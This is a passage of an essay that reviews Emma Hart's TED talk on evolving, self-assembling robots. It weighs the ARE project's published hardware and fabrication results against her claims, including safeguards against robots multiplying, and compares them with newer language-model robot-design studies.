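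The limit on parts is a good answer to the risk that the robots will multiply, since sixty organs, at four to a robot, allow only 15 robots at a time. But the arm can reuse organs, and at six robots a day it could build more than 2,000 successive robots from those 60 in a year if nothing broke. The limit therefore does much less to restrict how far the robots' designs can drift.

The safeguard also depends on the parts coming from Earth. Eiben's printer fed with local materials would solve the problem of the missing tool, but it would also remove Winfield's built-in limit. Digital Trends notes that the safeguard presumably holds only while robots can't gather materials and print critical components. The article quotes Hale, who was building the fabricator, as saying that a fully autonomous system doing a real-world task was "several decades away". Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots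 to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade, and argued that waiting for problems to appear would probably mean acting too late.

Fumiya Iida, one of the mother robot's builders, had offered a broader reassurance in 2015. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he accepted that such machines would need careful monitoring, but wrote that his team's robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control", because engineers build technology piece by piece, by understanding how and why things work. That reasoning is fair for a few glued cubes that a desktop computer operates, but it is a weak basis for "always". Artificial evolution can produce a working design without anyone understanding it, and Iida reports in the same article that some of his robots surprised the team. He also saw no reason why such robots couldn't one day become mothers themselves,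 which would remove the central fabricator that Hart and Winfield were relying on.

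## After the talk: its audience and the project's results

The podcast TED Talks Daily released the audio of Hart's talk on 14 March 2022, and TED Tech released it again on 29 April under a different title. The talk had more than 1.8 million views by May 2025, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 120* (2025). That is a large audience for the subject. A TED talk by Hod Lipson, who co-created GOLEM, *Building "self-aware" robots* (Lipson, 2007), had about 1.5 million views by April 2024.

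Few viewers seem to have written about Hart's talk. In *Emma Hart about Self-Assembling Robots and the Potential of Artificial Evolution*, a short post on the blog TechAcute, Isak wrote that her ideas "could lead to something big" and asked readers whether they would be comfortable with robots that evolve on their own, but he didn't assess how well the method works. Nobody appears to have published a substantial criticism of the talk itself, but this is only weak evidence that experts agreed with it, since they could criticize the project's technical papers instead. ZME Science's piece about robots getting out of control responded to Hart's New Scientist article rather than to the talk.

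The most detailed test of her claims came from her own project, in two papers that she co-wrote.

### How the hardware narrowed the search

In August 2023 the ARE team published *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*. They offered it as a set of lessons and described it as "not a presentation of a successful system for others to replicate". The main lesson was that every hardware decision had reduced the range of robots available to evolution.

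The viable phenotype space is only part of what the team called the evolvable phenotype space, which contains every robot that a blueprint can describe. Some of those robots can't be built, which is a separate problem from the reality gap. A better simulator can narrow the gap, but it can't make those robots buildable.

ARE's printer had a bed 28 cm square. The standard base for the head, the unit with the computer and battery, took up 13 cm in each direction, leaving a margin of about 7.5 cm around it. The program made skeletons out of cubes 1.8 cm wide, so evolved skeletons could extend roughly four cubes beyond the base on each side. There was more room upwards, but the arm attached organs and cables from above, so the space over the head and every organ had to stay empty.

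The worst restriction was that every skeleton had a flat underside with nothing attached to it, because the printer builds upwards from a flat plate. Evolution couldn't change the underside, which is one of the most useful parts to vary on a robot that has to cross uneven ground.

Electrical power, which simulators usually treat as unlimited, ruled out many more designs. Each organ drew current through a headphone cable with a resistance of about one ohm, so the cable lost one volt for every amp it carried. The system could lose about two volts before an organ's electronics cut out. In a leg with two joints, the first cable carries the current for both joints and the second carries only the outer joint's. If the inner joint draws I₁ amps and the outer joint draws I₂, the leg works reliably only when

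(I₁ + I₂) + I₂ = I₁ + 2I₂ ≤ 2

An amp for the outer joint therefore uses twice as much of the budget as an amp for the inner one. With the inner joint at its maximum of 1.25 amps, the outer joint can have only about 0.37 amps. ARE limited its legs to two joints, which excluded the snake-like bodies that other researchers had evolved.

Part of this trouble came from the ambition Hart described on stage. The team hoped the robots would eventually run unattended and recharge themselves, which would have been much harder to do safely with lithium batteries, so they chose a weaker type. They concluded that "designing for ambitious goals can end up being detrimental to achieving realistic ones".

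The team also made every skeleton include a ring around the head, so that there would always be somewhere to put organs. With so little room around the ring, evolution mostly produced flat, ring-shaped robots. One had wheels on one side and castors (free-rolling balls) on the other, and it drove straight because the castors caught in the gaps between floor tiles. On a smooth floor it would probably have turned in circles. A few skeletons had more inventive designs. One had a wedge of plastic that let the robot nudge its way round the corners of obstacles without sensing them. This is the sort of design Hart had in mind, but the team described such cases as rare.

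### Why filtering and repair reduced diversity

Evolution keeps producing blueprints for robots that nobody can build, and the team tried two ways to deal with them. Filtering, which the 2019 demonstration used, stops them from having offspring. If a good design is two mutations away from a current robot, and the design in between has a wheel that the arm can't reach, filtering removes the one in between and evolution can't get to the good design by that route. Filtering removed a large proportion of ARE's robots, and the few surviving lineages took over the population.

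Repair changes the body after the program has read the blueprint, for example by adding plastic under an overhang that the printer can't make. More lineages survive than with filtering, so repair preserves more diversity. But blueprints with different overhangs might produce nearly the same solid block. A small mutation may then change nothing or change the body a great deal, which makes it hard to refine a fairly good design. Many of the repaired robots also looked alike.

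Another possibility is to write blueprints in a form that can describe only buildable robots. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, tried something close to this with a grammar that generates bodies from fixed rules. Every body it produced satisfied the structural rules, compared with 0 to 82% for methods that edited designs without a grammar. But the search did no better than strong general-purpose methods at finding good robots, and a body could follow all the rules and still be unable to walk. The study ran entirely in simulation, so it leaves out most of what limited ARE, such as batteries, cables and the reach of an arm.

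The ARE team advised designing hardware around the kinds of variation that matter most for the task. This is sensible but awkward for Hart's argument, because nobody knows which kinds those are in an unknown place. ARE's engineers knew exactly what their test arena looked like, yet built robots whose undersides couldn't evolve. Designing the parts for an asteroid would presumably be harder.

### Joining simulated and physical evolution

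In October 2024 Buchanan and colleagues reported the first run of ARE's loop between simulation and hardware. Each round had four steps:

1. Ten separate simulated populations tested 50 robots each, making 500 designs. In the first round, each population started from 25 random robots.
2. The team chose five of the 500 for their high scores and unusual bodies, and built them.
3. Each built robot ran ten times with its control settings from simulation. It then tried 80 small variations on those settings and repeated the best one ten times. The average of the last ten runs was its fitness score.
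4. A program ranked the five robots by fitness score and by how varied their mutated offspring would be. Mutated copies of the top robot started four of the next ten populations, copies of the second started three, the third two and the fourth one.

The team completed four rounds and built 20 robots. Each robot ran 100 physical trials, for a total of 2,000. The robots explored an indoor arena about two metres square, with barriers and a floor of 64 tiles, and scored points for the share of tiles they visited.

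The results were mixed. Using settings taken directly from simulation, the second round's robots did clearly better than the first round's, but the third round's did worse. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the simulated search may have moved towards robots that transferred badly to hardware but learned well once built. When they compared robots of the same rank across rounds, they also found an upward trend. Five robots a round is too few to tell a trend from luck, and they say that more experiments are needed. They report no comparison run without the physical stage, so it isn't clear how much the building and testing helped.

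This loop was simpler than the one Hart had described. The physical robots only supplied blueprints for the next simulated populations, so none of them produced offspring with a simulated robot. The physical results affected which robots bred, but they weren't used to correct the simulator.

Correcting the simulator would have been difficult anyway, because it was wrong by a different amount for each robot. Buchanan and colleagues call this the heterogeneous reality gap, and they report it for each robot instead of giving a single figure. They compared six robots that had done about equally well in simulation, visiting between 14 and 18 tiles. On the real floor, the robots with legs did better at first, because wheels got trapped on the edges of tiles. All six improved after trying new control settings, and the wheeled robots seemed to gain the most.

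This makes it hard to decide which robots should breed. Scoring robots before they learn would probably favour legs, while scoring them afterwards would favour wheels. Both are reasonable ways to score a physical robot, but they could send evolution in different directions. So physical testing doesn't settle which robot is best, though the plan to give physical results more weight seemed to assume it would.

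### How well the fabricator worked

After each four-hour print, the printer's bed needed around 25 minutes to cool, and attaching the remaining parts took three to six minutes. Buchanan and colleagues expected one fabricator to make about ten robots a week in a lab that keeps normal working hours. They estimated that a thousand robots would take 23 months with one printer, or four months with two fabricators and six printers. They built 20 robots, a fifth of the number the mother robot made in a single experiment.

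Reliability was a bigger problem. The fabricator assembled only 11 of the 20 robots without a fault, whereas the mother robot managed about 95% with much simpler parts. ARE's arm had no camera and reached for each part in its expected position. It failed to grip a part four times, mostly because a person had put the part in the wrong place. Cables failed to plug in properly three times, and the other two faults involved the assembly stand and a lost message between the computer and the gripper.

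If each robot has an 11 in 20 chance of being assembled correctly, the chance of assembling ten in a row without help is about one in 400 (0.55¹⁰). Someone in a lab can fix a failed assembly, but on an asteroid a single fault could end the mission. The assembly steps depend on one another, so one failure can cause others.

Buchanan and colleagues concluded that, for the near future, a person would have to watch the fabricator. Running the system "completely autonomously", an option Hart had described, was therefore not yet possible nearly three years after the talk. Her 2020 statement that the teams had what they needed to build robots without human intervention looks optimistic. Many of the faults seem fixable, though. Another group's assembly system already uses a camera to check where parts are, although it relies on tags that a freely shaped skeleton wouldn't have.

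### Robots outside the laboratory

None of ARE's robots appears to have worked at a nuclear or space site. The 2024 experiment took place in the indoor arena, and neither paper reports the planned trial in a mock nuclear plant.

Another group, led by Sam Kriegman, has built what he calls "the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer" in Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026). The team started with a half-metre leg made of two sticks joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. In simulation, a program evolved ways of joining several of these legs into one body. People then built the best designs with three, four and five legs. The robots crossed gravel, grass, tree roots, sand and mud without retraining, and they could turn themselves back over and keep moving after losing a leg.

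This is good evidence that evolution in simulation can produce bodies that cope with rough ground. It is much weaker evidence for robots that reproduce on site, because people bolt the legs together by hand, as *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes. The identical legs give evolution less freedom than ARE's printed skeletons do, but they don't need a four-hour print for each new body, and each leg carries its own power, which avoids ARE's cable problem.

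The ARE team had argued that practical uses would increasingly need the flexibility of printed bodies. So far, robots made from simpler parts have progressed further, though the comparison is a little unfair to ARE, which was also trying to automate how its robots were built.

### Language models as robot designers

Hart was still discussing robots for space exploration in May 2025, when Robohub published her podcast interview, "Evolving robots to explore other planets". By then evolution was one of several ways to design a robot's body and brain together. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a hundred recent studies, including some that use large AI models. They note that even a small change to a robot's body can make its old control software useless, the problem Hart's kindergarten was meant to solve.

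In her 2026 lecture *Machines designing Machines*, Hart described language models and artificial evolution as tools that are speeding up automated robot design. She said full automation depends on advances in materials, 3D printing and assembly, which fits the ARE project's findings. She also planned to discuss the ethics of autonomous robot design, which she did not cover in the TED talk.

A language model can write a robot's design as code, read a report of what went wrong in simulation and revise the design in response, whereas mutation makes random changes. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in this way to design flexible robots that bend when motors pull on internal cables. When they simply asked the model for complete designs, almost none worked in the simulator. They then gave separate copies of the model jobs such as proposing ideas, writing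 the code and criticising the result, and sent these copies the simulator's error reports for up to eight rounds of revision.

With this feedback, 96% of the designs were physically plausible in simulation, and about 27% learned to do their task. The success rate was 79% for pushing a button and 7% for opening drawers, and no robot learned to brush a wall with controlled force. GPT-5 was no longer new when the study appeared, so current models may well do better.

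Chen and colleagues printed and assembled three of the successful designs, all grippers or catchers, and these performed their tasks in the real world. The team had picked strong designs that were fairly easy to build, so three successes don't show how often designs that succeed in simulation would work once built. Other designs that did well in simulation were impossible to make, because their cables passed through parts of the body or their motors were far too powerful for their size. ARE faced the same problem of viable phenotype space, though it used a different design method.

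Each design took about nine minutes and cost 73 cents. ARE could already produce simulated designs far faster than it could print them, so a language model would help it mainly by proposing better robots. The model could be valuable if it reduced the number of robots that people or machines had to build, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with evolution on this measure.

In *LACE-CRAFT*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to change both a robot's body and the rewards that train its control software. On five simulated movement tasks, their robots scored 6 to 92% higher than those from an earlier language-model method. The models could change a body's dimensions but not how its joints connected, so the search was much narrower than ARE's.

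Wen and colleagues also built one four-legged robot, which walked indoors. They simplified its torso for printing, and a person had to design the screw holes and fastenings. Thin connections in the printed parts tended to break. The team didn't measure how closely the robot matched its simulation, and left it to future work to give the language models video and measurements from the physical robot. Lipson and Pollack had called for that kind of feedback in 2000.
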